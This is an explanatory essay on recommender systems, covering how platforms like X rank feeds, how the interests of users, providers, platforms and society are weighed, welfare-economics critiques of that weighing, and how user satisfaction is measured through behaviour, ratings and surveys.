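# Trade-offs between user satisfaction and other stakeholder values in recommender systems

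## How a recommender system ranks items, and whose interests are at stake

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person. The items may be songs, videos, news articles, products, job openings or other people's posts. The person who receives them is the user, the organisation that runs the software is the platform, and whoever makes or supplies the items (a musician, a seller, an employer, a publisher) is a provider. Platforms use recommender systems because they have far more items than anyone could look through.

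At its simplest, a recommender system is a scoring function. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, write it as f(u, i, R). It takes a user u, an item i and the record R of past interactions between users and items, such as ratings, clicks and purchases, and returns a score that the platform uses to sort the items. If the score only predicts the user's preferences, an item the user likes more should never score below one the user likes less. If the platform also adds points for, say, little-known musicians, that order is no longer guaranteed, because the score now combines the interests of several parties.

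### The ranking pipeline

Running the best model on every item for every request would take too long, so platforms narrow down the items in stages. X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest example to follow because it has published much of its code.

The pipeline starts by gathering candidates. When a user opens X's For You feed, the system collects about 1,700 posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which examined the code that X released in 2025. Some of the posts come from accounts the user follows, and the system finds the rest through models of the user's interests. Engineers build this stage to miss as few relevant items as possible, even if it lets in some irrelevant ones. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as putting recall (the share of relevant items that are retrieved) ahead of precision (the share of retrieved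 items that are relevant). This stage matters a good deal to providers, because an item that never enters the pool gains nothing from fair treatment later on.

Filters then discard any item that breaks a fixed rule. In X's code, the discarded items include posts more than 48 hours old, duplicates and posts the user has already seen.

For each remaining candidate, a model predicts how the user will respond. X's (2026) documentation for a newer version of the feed lists fifteen possible actions, including liking, replying to, reposting, sharing and lingering on a post, as well as blocking the author and reporting the post. The model bases its predictions on the user's own history of such actions. Engagement is the general term for what users do with items, from clicks and watch time to likes and shares.

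Next the system turns the predictions into one score, usually by a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives it. Blocks and reports carry negative weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which express the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth. In the code X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In the weights X published in August 2026, the reply weight was down to 5.

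A made-up example shows how much the ranking depends on that judgment. Suppose a post about a disputed refereeing decision has a 2% chance of drawing a reply from a certain user, a 2% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like. For a holiday photo, the chances are 0.5%, 5% and 40%. With a reply weight of 13.5, the refereeing post scores 0.34 and the photo about 0.32, so the refereeing post ranks higher. If the reply weight is lowered to 5 and the other two weights stay the same, the scores become 0.17 and 0.275, and the photo ranks higher even though the predictions haven't changed.

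The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that platforms change these weights often. Instagram's main feed uses the same kind of formula. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta, which owns Instagram, tune the weights against a few top-level metrics and test every new term in a live randomised experiment. Adding a term takes only a configuration change, which the engineers can ship or undo within hours. Engineering difficulty therefore rarely stops a platform from giving some interest more weight.

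After scoring each item, the system re-ranks the list to account for things that individual scores miss. X lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, so that one person does not fill the feed. By default, its 2025 code also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user does not follow, and by 0.75 if it is a reply. A post that meets both conditions keeps about 56% of its original score. X can override these defaults, and outsiders cannot see the values it uses. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommender systems, lists diversity, fairness and making money as the usual aims of re-ranking. After this stage, X's software mixes in advertisements and shows the result.

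The platform records whether the user taps, replies or scrolls past, and uses this record to make later predictions. An item that nobody saw adds nothing to the record, so early exposure tends to matter to a provider later as well.

Platforms rank for more than the predicted engagement in the formula. Filters, diversity adjustments and advertisements also change the final list. *Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, quotes Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) as saying that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement".

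### The parties with a stake

Researchers were slow to consider interests other than those of users. The first recommender systems suggested newsgroup posts, which were free, or films and restaurants that somebody else sold. Because the systems were not involved in any sale, researchers naturally asked only whether users got what they wanted. They compared recommendations with users' known preferences and averaged the accuracy over all users. Commercial operators, meanwhile, routinely weighed profit and the needs of sellers.

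The term "multistakeholder recommendation" dates from 2017, according to *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025). Before then, scattered papers in recommender research had combined profit with accuracy, but they shared no theory or name. Economists already had a theory of businesses that earn money by bringing different groups together. A standard example is OpenTable, which lets diners book restaurants for free and charges the restaurants for each reservation.

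*Multistakeholder Recommendation*, by Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect the delivery of recommendations or is affected by it, a definition adapted from management theory. Burke and colleagues divide this very broad group into six types, which they illustrate with an imaginary music-streaming service. Five are users, providers, the platform, "upstream" people whom the system affects through the providers, and "downstream" people whom it affects through users' choices. The sixth type is third parties, who never deal with the system but still have an interest in how it works.

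| Party | In music streaming | What they may want | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Listener | Enjoyment, wellbeing, personal development | Ratings, reviews, sharing |
| Provider | Performing artist, record label | Income, a growing market | Revenue, exposure, listening trends |
| Platform | Streaming service | Income, loyal customers | Revenue, customer retention |
| Upstream | Songwriter | Income, recognition | Royalties |
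| Downstream | Concert venue | Income, help with planning its schedule | Ticket and merchandise sales |
| Third party | Regulator, the wider public | Fair representation, a place for local music | Share of recommendations going to female or local artists |

The wishes in the last row come from Himan Abdollahpouri's dissertation, *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020), which treats society and the law as possible stakeholders in music recommendation. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introductory text, counts society as a stakeholder wherever a service reaches a large part of the population, for instance when a social media feed reinforces some political opinions more than others. Regulators can also give their wishes legal force. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters in plain language. Services with more than 45 million monthly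 users in the EU must also offer at least one version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling. The paper *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) adds another group of stakeholders, the people an item is about, such as a community in the news, who may have neither written nor read the article.

Some of these wishes conflict. A streaming service may earn more by favouring famous artists, which leaves fewer slots for lesser-known musicians trying to build an audience. Listeners can also lose out if the platform favours a song because it is cheap to license. On its public page about recommendations, Spotify puts listener satisfaction first but acknowledges that the cost of content and its potential to make money may influence what it recommends.

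Whether users compete with each other depends on the item. Recommending an attractive job to one applicant increases competition for everyone else who sees it, but recommending a hit song to one listener doesn't make it less available to others.

The parties' interests also partly align. *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017), one of the field's founding papers, assumes that a system ultimately maximises the platform's interest, but argues that this interest depends on those of the other parties. A job seeker who gets useless suggestions may move to a competitor, and so may an employer whose openings never reach suitable candidates. This is a good argument for parties who can leave, but it is much weaker for a songwriter, a concert venue or the public, who can't punish the platform for a bad ranking by closing an account.

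### Utility, satisfaction and the Pareto frontier

To compare these interests, researchers need a measure of utility, a number for how well an outcome serves a stakeholder. *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2017) proposed defining utility explicitly for each stakeholder. For a musician who wants a larger audience, Burke and colleagues count the people outside the artist's regular audience who were recommended one of the artist's songs and played it to the end, then divide by the size of the regular audience. An artist with 10,000 regular listeners and 500 such newcomers scores 0.05. This measure is crude, and every utility measure involves similar compromises. Someone who plays one song to the end may not become a fan, and a superstar with a huge regular audience could score low even if the system serves them well.

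Two obvious measures of how well a recommender system serves users are engagement, which the platform already records, and user satisfaction, which is how good users say their recommendations or experience are when asked. The two can differ because people watch things they later wish they had skipped.

Once each stakeholder has a utility function, every possible ranking can be described by a list of numbers, one for each stakeholder. One ranking is plainly better than another if it leaves no stakeholder worse off and at least one better off. Rankings that no alternative beats in this way form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Once a ranking is on the frontier, no stakeholder can gain without another losing.

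Burke and colleagues reproduce a simulation in which a shop picks the most profitable products from those whose predicted rating for a given customer clears a threshold. With the threshold at 4.9, customers see very relevant products, but the shop has so few to choose from that it earns little extra. At 3.0, it can pick products with high margins, but customers turn many of them down. Profit peaks at 4.5. Raising the threshold further makes the recommendations more relevant but reduces profit, whereas a shop that goes from 3.0 to 4.5 increases both. Putting the customer first can therefore raise or lower profit, depending on the threshold the shop starts from.

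There is some evidence that large platforms are not yet on the frontier, even though they tune their systems constantly. Chen and colleagues noticed that on Instagram, the predicted chance that a user will like a post largely reflects how readily that user likes posts in general. They kept that prediction in the score and added a separately weighted term for how far it exceeds the user's usual level, or a similar baseline for the post or the pool of candidates. In live tests of six such terms, they compared the two-part version with each part alone. Of 26 comparisons, 17 significantly favoured the two-part version and one went against it. They also proved that the new formula can generally produce rankings that no reweighting of the old term can. An engineer who only adjusts the weights may therefore mistake the limits of one formula for the frontier. The gains in the live tests were on the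 platform's own metrics, though, so it is unclear whether anyone else benefited.

The simulation by Li and Gao bears more directly on the public's interest. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and added a rule that lowers a post's score when it is predicted to get few replies or quotes, the reactions that take some thought. At a middle setting, posts linking to low-credibility websites lost 5% of their share of exposure, while predicted engagement per view rose by about 17%. Adjusting the ranking weights alone did not achieve this, and in some cases made matters worse. The result is encouraging but fairly narrow, because the engagement figures are predictions, no real users were asked whether they were satisfied, and the rule did not push down posts whose individual claims were misleading.

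The change also left low-credibility publishers worse off, since they lost exposure. If they count as stakeholders with an equal claim, the old ranking might have been on the frontier after all. The same applies to providers generally. If the total amount of attention is fixed, one musician's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Improvements that leave nobody worse off are easier to find between parties who want different things, such as a listener who wants enjoyment and a songwriter who wants royalties.

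The claim that a change will make users worse off is a factual claim about a particular system, change and measure, and it may be false. The most direct way to test it is to give a random group of users the new ranking, leave the others with the old one, and measure the effects on each stakeholder.

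## What makes a recommendation good

A field experiment can show how a new ranking changed clicks, sales or survey answers. Whether the change was an improvement depends on what makes a recommendation good, which researchers have defined in more than one way.

### Three definitions

Computer scientists often describe a recommender system's task as finding good items. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, object that this is too broad to be much help unless someone also specifies which items are available, what counts as a good recommendation and how to evaluate the system's performance. They distinguish three ways of specifying these.

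The simplest definition of a good recommendation is an item the user accepts, for example by buying it in an online shop or clicking on it on a news site. Recommending then becomes a prediction problem, and designers can check their predictions against what users do. This definition is precise and easy to apply, but it counts the purchase of a coat as a success even if the shopper regrets it a week later.

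Under a more demanding definition, a good recommendation helps the user make a decision. A good hotel recommendation helps a traveller choose well, given the purpose of the trip and the traveller's ability to weigh the options. Milano and colleagues cite work that lists six ways people choose: by an option's features, its expected consequences, past experience, what other people do, a standing rule, or trial and error. Someone who always stays with the same hotel chain needs different help from someone who compares every price. This definition is closer to what users hope for, but it is harder to apply because booking records don't include the reasons for users' choices.

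Rodriguez and Watkins took this idea about as far as it can go in *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (2009). They imagined "eudaemonic" systems, from the Greek word for flourishing, that would guide people towards a deeply satisfying life. The most ambitious would meet a need before the person felt it. Milano and colleagues call the approach practically unfeasible because thousands of years of reflection have not settled what a good human life is. That is a good reason not to build one theory of the good life into a ranking for millions of people, but it is a weaker objection to modest decision support, since a system can help someone find a suitable flat without such a theory.

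Under the third definition, a good recommendation has an outcome that serves not only the user but also other parties, such as providers, the platform and society. A booking site that sends every visitor to the same twenty hotels might support each traveller's decision well and still ruin the other hotels in town. Milano and colleagues reviewed 37 works on the ethics of recommendation and found that most took the user's point of view, even on fairness and privacy.

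### Loss of utility and violation of rights

Milano and colleagues classify the ethical problems of recommender systems by whether a system reduces a stakeholder's utility or violates their rights, and by whether it does so immediately or by exposing someone to a risk.

| | Immediate harm | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of utility | Inaccurate recommendations | A/B testing, in which a platform tries a new version on some of its users |
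| Violation of rights | Unfair treatment, encroachment on autonomy | Leaks of sensitive information |

A/B testing appears in the table because the new version may be worse than the old one. The same risk applies to any randomised experiment on a live platform, including one that researchers run for the public's benefit.

Exposing people to risk can wrong them even if nothing bad happens. A doctor who treats a patient negligently has done wrong even if the patient recovers. By the same reasoning, a platform that stores medical information carelessly wrongs its users whether or not anyone steals it.

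Designers can measure utility, whereas rights usually act as constraints on what anyone may do. The difference becomes important when a designer combines interests in one formula. Suppose a platform could slightly improve the recommendations of a million people by passing one user's medical searches to another company. If the designer treats privacy as one more quantity, the aim is to maximise

U − λV

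where U is total utility, V is the number of privacy violations and λ is the penalty for each. However large the penalty, a big enough gain in U will exceed it, and the formula will then favour the violation. If the designer treats privacy as a right, the aim is to maximise U among only those options for which V = 0. The million small gains no longer matter, because passing on the searches is not one of the options.

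Designers cannot easily be this strict about risk, because any system that stores personal data might leak it. Banning every risk of a violation would also ban personalised recommendations. Designers therefore have to decide how much risk to tolerate, which involves some weighing of risks against benefits. They can still hold to that limit regardless of revenue, instead of accepting more risk whenever it brings in enough money.

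### Recommendation as welfare economics

*Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, 2021) considers only utility and leaves rights aside. It adopts consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter morally, because designers mostly do, but it explicitly does not endorse it. Designers probably favour this view because consequences are easier to build into software. The paper's main finding is that multistakeholder research follows the methods of neoclassical welfare economics.

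Welfare economics studies how to divide limited resources so that people end up as well off as possible. Most economists equate a person's welfare with the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and they often infer those preferences from choices. A recommender system that predicts what users will choose, and counts a correct prediction as a benefit to them, rests on the same two assumptions. A multistakeholder system also counts the welfare of other parties. Milano and colleagues compare such a system to a social planner, an imaginary official in economics who allocates goods for everyone's benefit.

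They give the example of an online shop that could recommend a single-use plastic product, which may suit each shopper best even though the combined waste leaves everybody worse off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people use the shop. Buying the plastic product instead of a reusable one gives the buyer 2 units of utility, and each purchase does 0.003 units of harm to each of the 1,000 people. A lone buyer gains 2 units and loses 0.003, so the plastic product is the right recommendation for any one user. If all 1,000 people buy it, each gains 2 units and loses 3, but a metric that only checks whether users accepted the recommendation would record 1,000 successes.

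The example is not a curiosity. Said (2026) has since drawn up a taxonomy of recurring conflicts between personalisation and sustainability.

Some researchers think the field needs more welfare economics. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* that accurate predictions about people do not automatically lead to good outcomes for them, so machine learning should adopt an explicit notion of social welfare. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) presents an algorithm that uses prices and a model of how users choose, so that a shop can maximise welfare instead of clicks.

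### Objections to adding up welfare

Nobody can list everyone a recommendation affects. Recommending a song may make its genre more popular, which may influence fashion and eventually the wider culture. Milano and colleagues admit that this problem probably has no general solution. They advise drawing a boundary, justifying it and leaving it open to challenge. This is sensible, but the result depends heavily on who draws the boundary. If the shop leaves out the people who live next to the landfill site, the plastic product will look better than it should.

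Stakeholder categories also overlap, so effects can be counted twice. On a dating site the users are also the providers, and almost all users are members of society. Suppose the plastic product is worth 4 units to its buyer instead of 2. If everybody buys it, each person gains 4 units and loses 3 to waste, so the 1,000 people gain 1,000 units in total. A designer who enters this total under "users" and then subtracts 3,000 units of waste under "society" gets −2,000, and rejects a product that makes everybody better off.

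Milano and colleagues consider defining stakeholder groups so that nobody belongs to more than one. They think this would be too restrictive, because the system could no longer represent conflicts between individual and collective interests. Counting each effect once, whatever the person's role, would avoid double counting. It wouldn't resolve the conflict for a shopper who buys a plastic product but would vote to ban it.

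Stakeholders' values are also measured in different units. A listener's enjoyment might be a rating out of five, a musician's income is in euros, and the public's interest in local music might be the percentage of all recommendations that are local. Adding these together requires deciding how much weight to give a unit of each, and the data do not determine this.

Measuring value in a single unit can still give some people more weight than others. Milano and colleagues describe how Spotify pooled subscription money and divided it among artists in proportion to their streams. Suppose two subscribers pay €10 each. One plays a famous singer 900 times, and the other plays a little-known band 100 times. Leaving aside Spotify's cut, the singer gets €18 and the band gets €2. If each subscriber's money went to the artists that subscriber played, the singer and the band would each get €10.

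In the talk *Evaluating recommender systems*, Milano calls this difficulty the aggregation problem and pairs it with an "individuation problem", which is that the stakeholders represented in the software may not match the real ones. For example, a family that shares a Netflix account may look like one viewer who loves both cartoons and crime dramas, and satisfying that viewer's preferences may not satisfy anyone in the family.

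Even a single user's preferences may be mistaken or inconsistent. For example, someone who usually picks sugary snacks over fruit may also care about staying healthy. Philosophers of economics call such preferences "dirty", and the ones the person would have with the right information and consistent reasoning "laundered". A recommender could try to satisfy only laundered preferences, but these are difficult to identify. The more promising methods involve watching people choose between the same options presented in different ways, and finding out what they knew and how well they could reason. Milano and colleagues point out that this is much harder to do in a recommender system.

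How serious this is depends on how preferences relate to welfare. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) defends the view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. A designer who accepts this needs to know what users' informed preferences are. On a rival view, preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, so a designer could keep using clicks as evidence but give less weight to those that tend to mislead.

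*Recommended Selves* suggests looking at second-order desires, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for what people want to want. Someone who watches a flashy video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos, consider them a waste of time, or have stopped scrolling to talk to a spouse. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case. To find out which desires users endorse, a platform would probably have to ask them.

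The most awkward problem for the economic approach is that recommendations shape the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. If a video service shows someone true-crime programmes until that person loves them, the preference is real, and satisfying it counts as a benefit. A system could therefore do well by making people easier to please. Milano and colleagues worry about this partly because predictable users are better targets for advertising.

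Some influence is welcome, though. *Recommended Selves* describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify were recommending to her. A measure of how well a ranking satisfies users' current preferences can't distinguish that kind of discovery from a craving the platform created.

Milano and colleagues reply that user-centred systems have most of the same problems. These systems also mistake families for individuals, learn people's bad habits and change the tastes they measure. They often involve comparing the interests of different parties too, but the comparison is hidden. For example, online shops commonly boost less popular products so that fewer items in their large catalogues go unsold. This is a concession to the shop's interests, but from a user-centred point of view it looks like a bias in the system. The multistakeholder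 approach at least makes the concession explicit, so that people can argue about its size.

This reply shows that anyone who rejects multistakeholder systems because they learn mistaken preferences should also reject user-centred systems. But both approaches could be wrong, so the reply does not establish that a total welfare score measures anything real.

The reply is also less convincing about units than about the other problems. A system can work out which of two films someone prefers without comparing that person's utility with anyone else's. A platform that ranked for the user alone would therefore avoid the aggregation problem, but it would give everyone else's interests a weight of zero, which needs its own moral defence.

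Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Researchers typically justify recommender systems by saying that the systems estimate people's preferences and then recommend what is good for them. Khosrowi and Beck think this justification relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have undermined. If they are right, the problem is serious even though user-centred systems share it.

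Doval and Smolin (2025) offer a method for calculating every combination of welfare levels that an algorithm could produce for the groups in a population. The method leaves the choice between these combinations to society, but somebody must first decide what counts as welfare for each group.

### Nudging and paternalism

If people's preferences are often mistaken, a platform could try to steer them towards what they would choose if they were better informed. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this a nudge, which means presenting options in a way that makes some choices more likely without taking any away. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein describes nudges as libertarian, because people remain free to choose, and paternalistic, because nudges may make up for missing information or a bias. A favourite example is the GPS device, which helps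 drivers get where they want to go.

A recommender system usually has to infer what its users want, whereas a driver enters the destination into a GPS device. Critics of nudging doubt that people always have consistent underlying preferences to infer. Milano and colleagues respond that recommender systems can't avoid influencing choices, because any way of presenting options affects what people choose and users could not cope without a ranking. They recommend auditing these effects and explaining recommendations to users, so that people can use the system for their own purposes.

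Recommender systems inevitably have some influence on users' choices, but not every kind of influence is acceptable. A grocery site might put fruit first because a customer has asked for help eating better, or because fruit has the highest profit margin. The customer sees the same page either way, but the site is doing what the customer asked only in the first case.

Participants in the debate also conflate overriding a preference for the user's own good with overriding it for the good of others. Recommending fruit to a habitual buyer of sweets for the sake of their health is paternalistic in the usual sense. Milano and colleagues also call it paternalistic to steer shoppers away from single-use plastic in the collective interest. But a rule that protects other people is not really paternalistic, and it is easier to defend, because shoppers can't dismiss waste that other people have to live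 with as none of the shop's business, as they fairly can with their own diet.

In *Social Influence for Societal Interest*, Fabbri (2023) builds on the 2021 paper and tries to answer the charge of paternalism. Fabbri proposes that the system ask users about the recommendations before making any, such as which categories it should use. Users have to answer, but they can answer as they like, and the system does not push them towards a particular item. This would suit conversational recommender systems, which exchange messages with the user. Fabbri argues that companies would have a reason to cooperate, because explicit answers would help them target their recommendations.

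This works well for the snacks, where the user's own goals are what matter. It does less for the plastic, since a shopper who asks for the cheapest option will still get it. The questions also create work for users. Milano and colleagues made this complaint about user controls in 2020, arguing that they shift responsibility onto users and protect some better than others, depending on their expertise. A user's settings can also reveal sensitive information, since someone who filters out a kind of content may be revealing that they find it distressing.

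### From values to metrics

Burke and colleagues start by asking the people concerned what they want. Their procedure for evaluating a recommender system has four stages, and researchers can return to an earlier stage whenever they learn something new.

Researchers first identify the stakeholders. The platform's staff can explain who the users are, where the items come from and which regulations apply. The researchers then interview users and providers, who often know of other people further along the chain. For instance, a music label can point them to songwriters. If the sample is representative, they can stop interviewing once further participants mention no new values or goals.

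The next stage is to find out what each group values and turn those values into goals. A value is a general standard, such as community or recognition, while a goal is specific enough to measure. A musician who values community might have the goal of reaching listeners outside the existing fan base. Burke and colleagues also recommend a risk analysis here, because a bad recommendation can harm some stakeholders much more than others. A poor job recommendation, for example, may matter far more than a poor song recommendation.

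Researchers then choose a metric for each goal. For the musician, this could be the number of newcomers who finish a song. The stakeholders themselves should check whether the metric reflects their goals and separates good results from bad ones. If the musician said that selling concert tickets matters more than having newcomers finish a song, the researchers would have to revise the metric.

The optional last stage combines the metrics into an overall judgment. Researchers may prefer to report the scores separately so readers can see where the system does well or badly. If they need a single verdict, they can weight the scores or turn some of them into constraints. A system must meet a hard constraint before its other scores are considered, so hard constraints are a natural way to handle rights. Burke and colleagues also warn against relying on averages, because a better average can hide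 a group that the system serves much worse.

Asking people directly avoids some of the problems with inferring preferences from behaviour, and gives researchers a better reason for including some stakeholders and leaving out others. But it doesn't establish how to weigh a songwriter's income against listeners' enjoyment, and the answers depend on who is asked. In *Project HERMES*, run by the Slovak research institute KInIT, business participants emphasised organisational goals and efficiency, while outside stakeholders cared more about well-being and the effects on society. Developers preferred values they could put into practice, such as accuracy and transparency. If developers choose the metrics, values that are harder to measure may drop out unnoticed between the second stage and the third.

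### Two catalogues of values

Researchers can start from existing lists of values. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 values under six themes. Burke and colleagues draw on this work but organise their values differently and add business values. The table combines Stray and colleagues' last three themes.

| Theme | Stray and colleagues | Burke and colleagues |
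|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3 values: usefulness, control, agency | Usefulness and enjoyment, control, privacy |
| Well-being | 11 values, including mental health, belonging, self-expression and entertainment | Well-being, community, recognition, personal growth |
| Legal and human rights | 7 values, including privacy, fairness, freedom of expression and accountability | Fairness, diversity, freedom of expression, accessibility, transparency |
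| Public discourse, safety and society | 11 values, including factual accuracy, civic engagement, safety, labour and environmental sustainability | Societal benefit, tradition, environmental sustainability, safety |
| Business | No separate theme | Revenue, growth, customer loyalty, brand reputation, creating demand |

Some of the differences have practical consequences. Stray and colleagues group privacy with legal and human rights, while Burke and colleagues group it with control, as something users may want to adjust. A user can give up some control in return for better recommendations, but a designer who treats privacy as a right may have to protect it whatever settings the user chooses. Listing something as a stakeholder value also doesn't establish that the stakeholder is entitled to it. For example, Burke and colleagues include changing users' behaviour to create demand as a possible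 business value. A company may well want this, but it worries people who think that platforms manufacture the preferences they satisfy.

Stray and colleagues compiled their list from four earlier collections, one of them a large BBC study of users, and from a workshop with about 40 people. Of the 29 who gave their affiliation, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all the participants were based in the United States, so the researchers also drew on other traditions, including feminist ethics of care and African philosophies that emphasise bonds between people. They do not claim that the list is complete or universal. It includes environmental sustainability, but neither the workshop participants nor the reviewed literature treated this as particularly relevant to online platforms. A company that set its priorities by such discussions might never consider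 the environmental effects of recommending the plastic product.

The values also conflict. One person's free expression can make others feel unsafe, and respect for privacy may stop a platform from warning someone about the early signs of a disease. Stray and colleagues describe a user who asks for dieting videos and whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder. They ask whether the platform may ignore the request, or even has a duty to, if research shows that such videos make eating disorders worse.

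If a good recommendation is one the user accepts, the platform should show the videos. If it is one that supports a good decision, the platform probably shouldn't, assuming it has guessed correctly about the disorder. And if privacy is a right, perhaps it shouldn't have guessed at all. Asking more stakeholders or combining their preferences more cleverly would not remove the disagreement. The 2022 preprint of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* says such methods "cannot excuse system designers from making consequential normative choices".

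## How user satisfaction is measured

Platforms and researchers can't observe satisfaction directly, so they infer it from what users do, what they say about particular items, whether they come back, and what they say they care about in general. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report. The two often conflict, so a ranking change made for ethical reasons can appear to lower satisfaction on one measure and raise it on another.

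### Clicks, watch time and the two selves

Netflix's early recommender relied on star ratings. But according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to behaviour such as clicks and purchases. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories from each reader's click history. Behavioural data cost little to collect and cover the many users who never answer a question.

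Behavior can be a misleading measure of satisfaction because people do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been the right thing to do.

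Their model of this problem imagines a user who scrolls through a feed one item at a time. The user has a reflective self, whose preferences the model treats as the real ones, and an impulsive self, which only reacts to the item on the screen. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
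- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. At first the reflective self is enjoying the feed, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average and brings a net gain of v − W on each. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average and loses W on each. This gives

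expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The second phase makes the session longer and the user worse off. The reflective self foresees this and stays off the platform if the expected utility is negative.

In an example with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Average session, in items | User's utility |
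|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are always longest at the point where the user gets nothing out of them. As moreishness increases, the platform sees engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quits "cold turkey".

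You can't tell from session lengths alone whether this is happening. Suppose the average session grows from 5 items to 10. If q has risen from 0.8 to 0.9 and p is still 0, the user's utility has doubled from 10 to 20. If q is still 0.8 and p has risen from 0 to 5/6, utility has halved to 5. The platform in the model can't distinguish these two cases, even though its only aim is to make its users happy.

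Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all the items have roughly equal value. Engagement can mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos may hold a viewer's attention for an hour when one short video would have been enough.

The model does not show how much of a real feed is valuable to users and how much just keeps them scrolling. To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also hard to stop consuming. The platform could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. Both methods assume that what users want on reflection is what counts, and someone who enjoys spending an evening on silly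 videos might disagree.

### Ratings

A rating is a direct report of what someone thought. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) breaks a film rating down into four parts: the film's general appeal, how generously the person uses the scale, the match between the person and the film, and noise. The noise includes the viewer's mood and company that evening, and the imprecision of turning an experience into stars. A recommender needs to isolate the match, but it receives only a single number combining all four parts.

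Ratings are also selective, because people mostly rate films they chose to watch, and they choose films they expect to like. The same person may rate the same film differently on another day. When a site displays a predicted rating, users' own ratings move towards it, which makes the site's predictions look more accurate than they are.

Another option is to ask people in advance. From March 2023 to May 2024, the film site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. They ignored 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 551 forecasts that members followed with an actual rating at least a day later. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no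 relationship.)

The members' advantage was limited, since the trained recommenders ranked an individual member's films about as well and did at least as well on old films with many ratings. The 551 forecasts are only about 2% of the forecasts members made, and they come from people keen enough to answer. Still, people evidently know things about their own tastes that aren't in their records, such as that a trailer didn't interest them.

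### Surveys in the feed

Many platforms now ask users about a single item right after they have seen it, so that they don't have to remember much. The answers depend a good deal on the question. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions about videos on a large social media platform. They asked users whether a video was worth their time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Each question received more than 58,000 answers across 18 countries.

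Users' average answers to the question about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with their answers to "worth your time" and 0.58 with their answers to the question about interests. The three questions measure related things, but even the stronger correlation means that one set of answers accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. Wanting to return was more closely related to "worth your time" for videos about learning or DIY, and to interest for videos about celebrities and fashion.

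The best account of what platforms have learned about such surveys is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024). Cunningham and colleagues held a one-day workshop with experts from industry and academia and checked the claims against public evidence, including leaked Facebook documents. Participants had often found that people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently. Five-point scales were also a problem because most people choose 4 or 5. YouTube has used a scale on which only the lowest option, "not good", is unfavourable and the highest is "absolutely outstanding".

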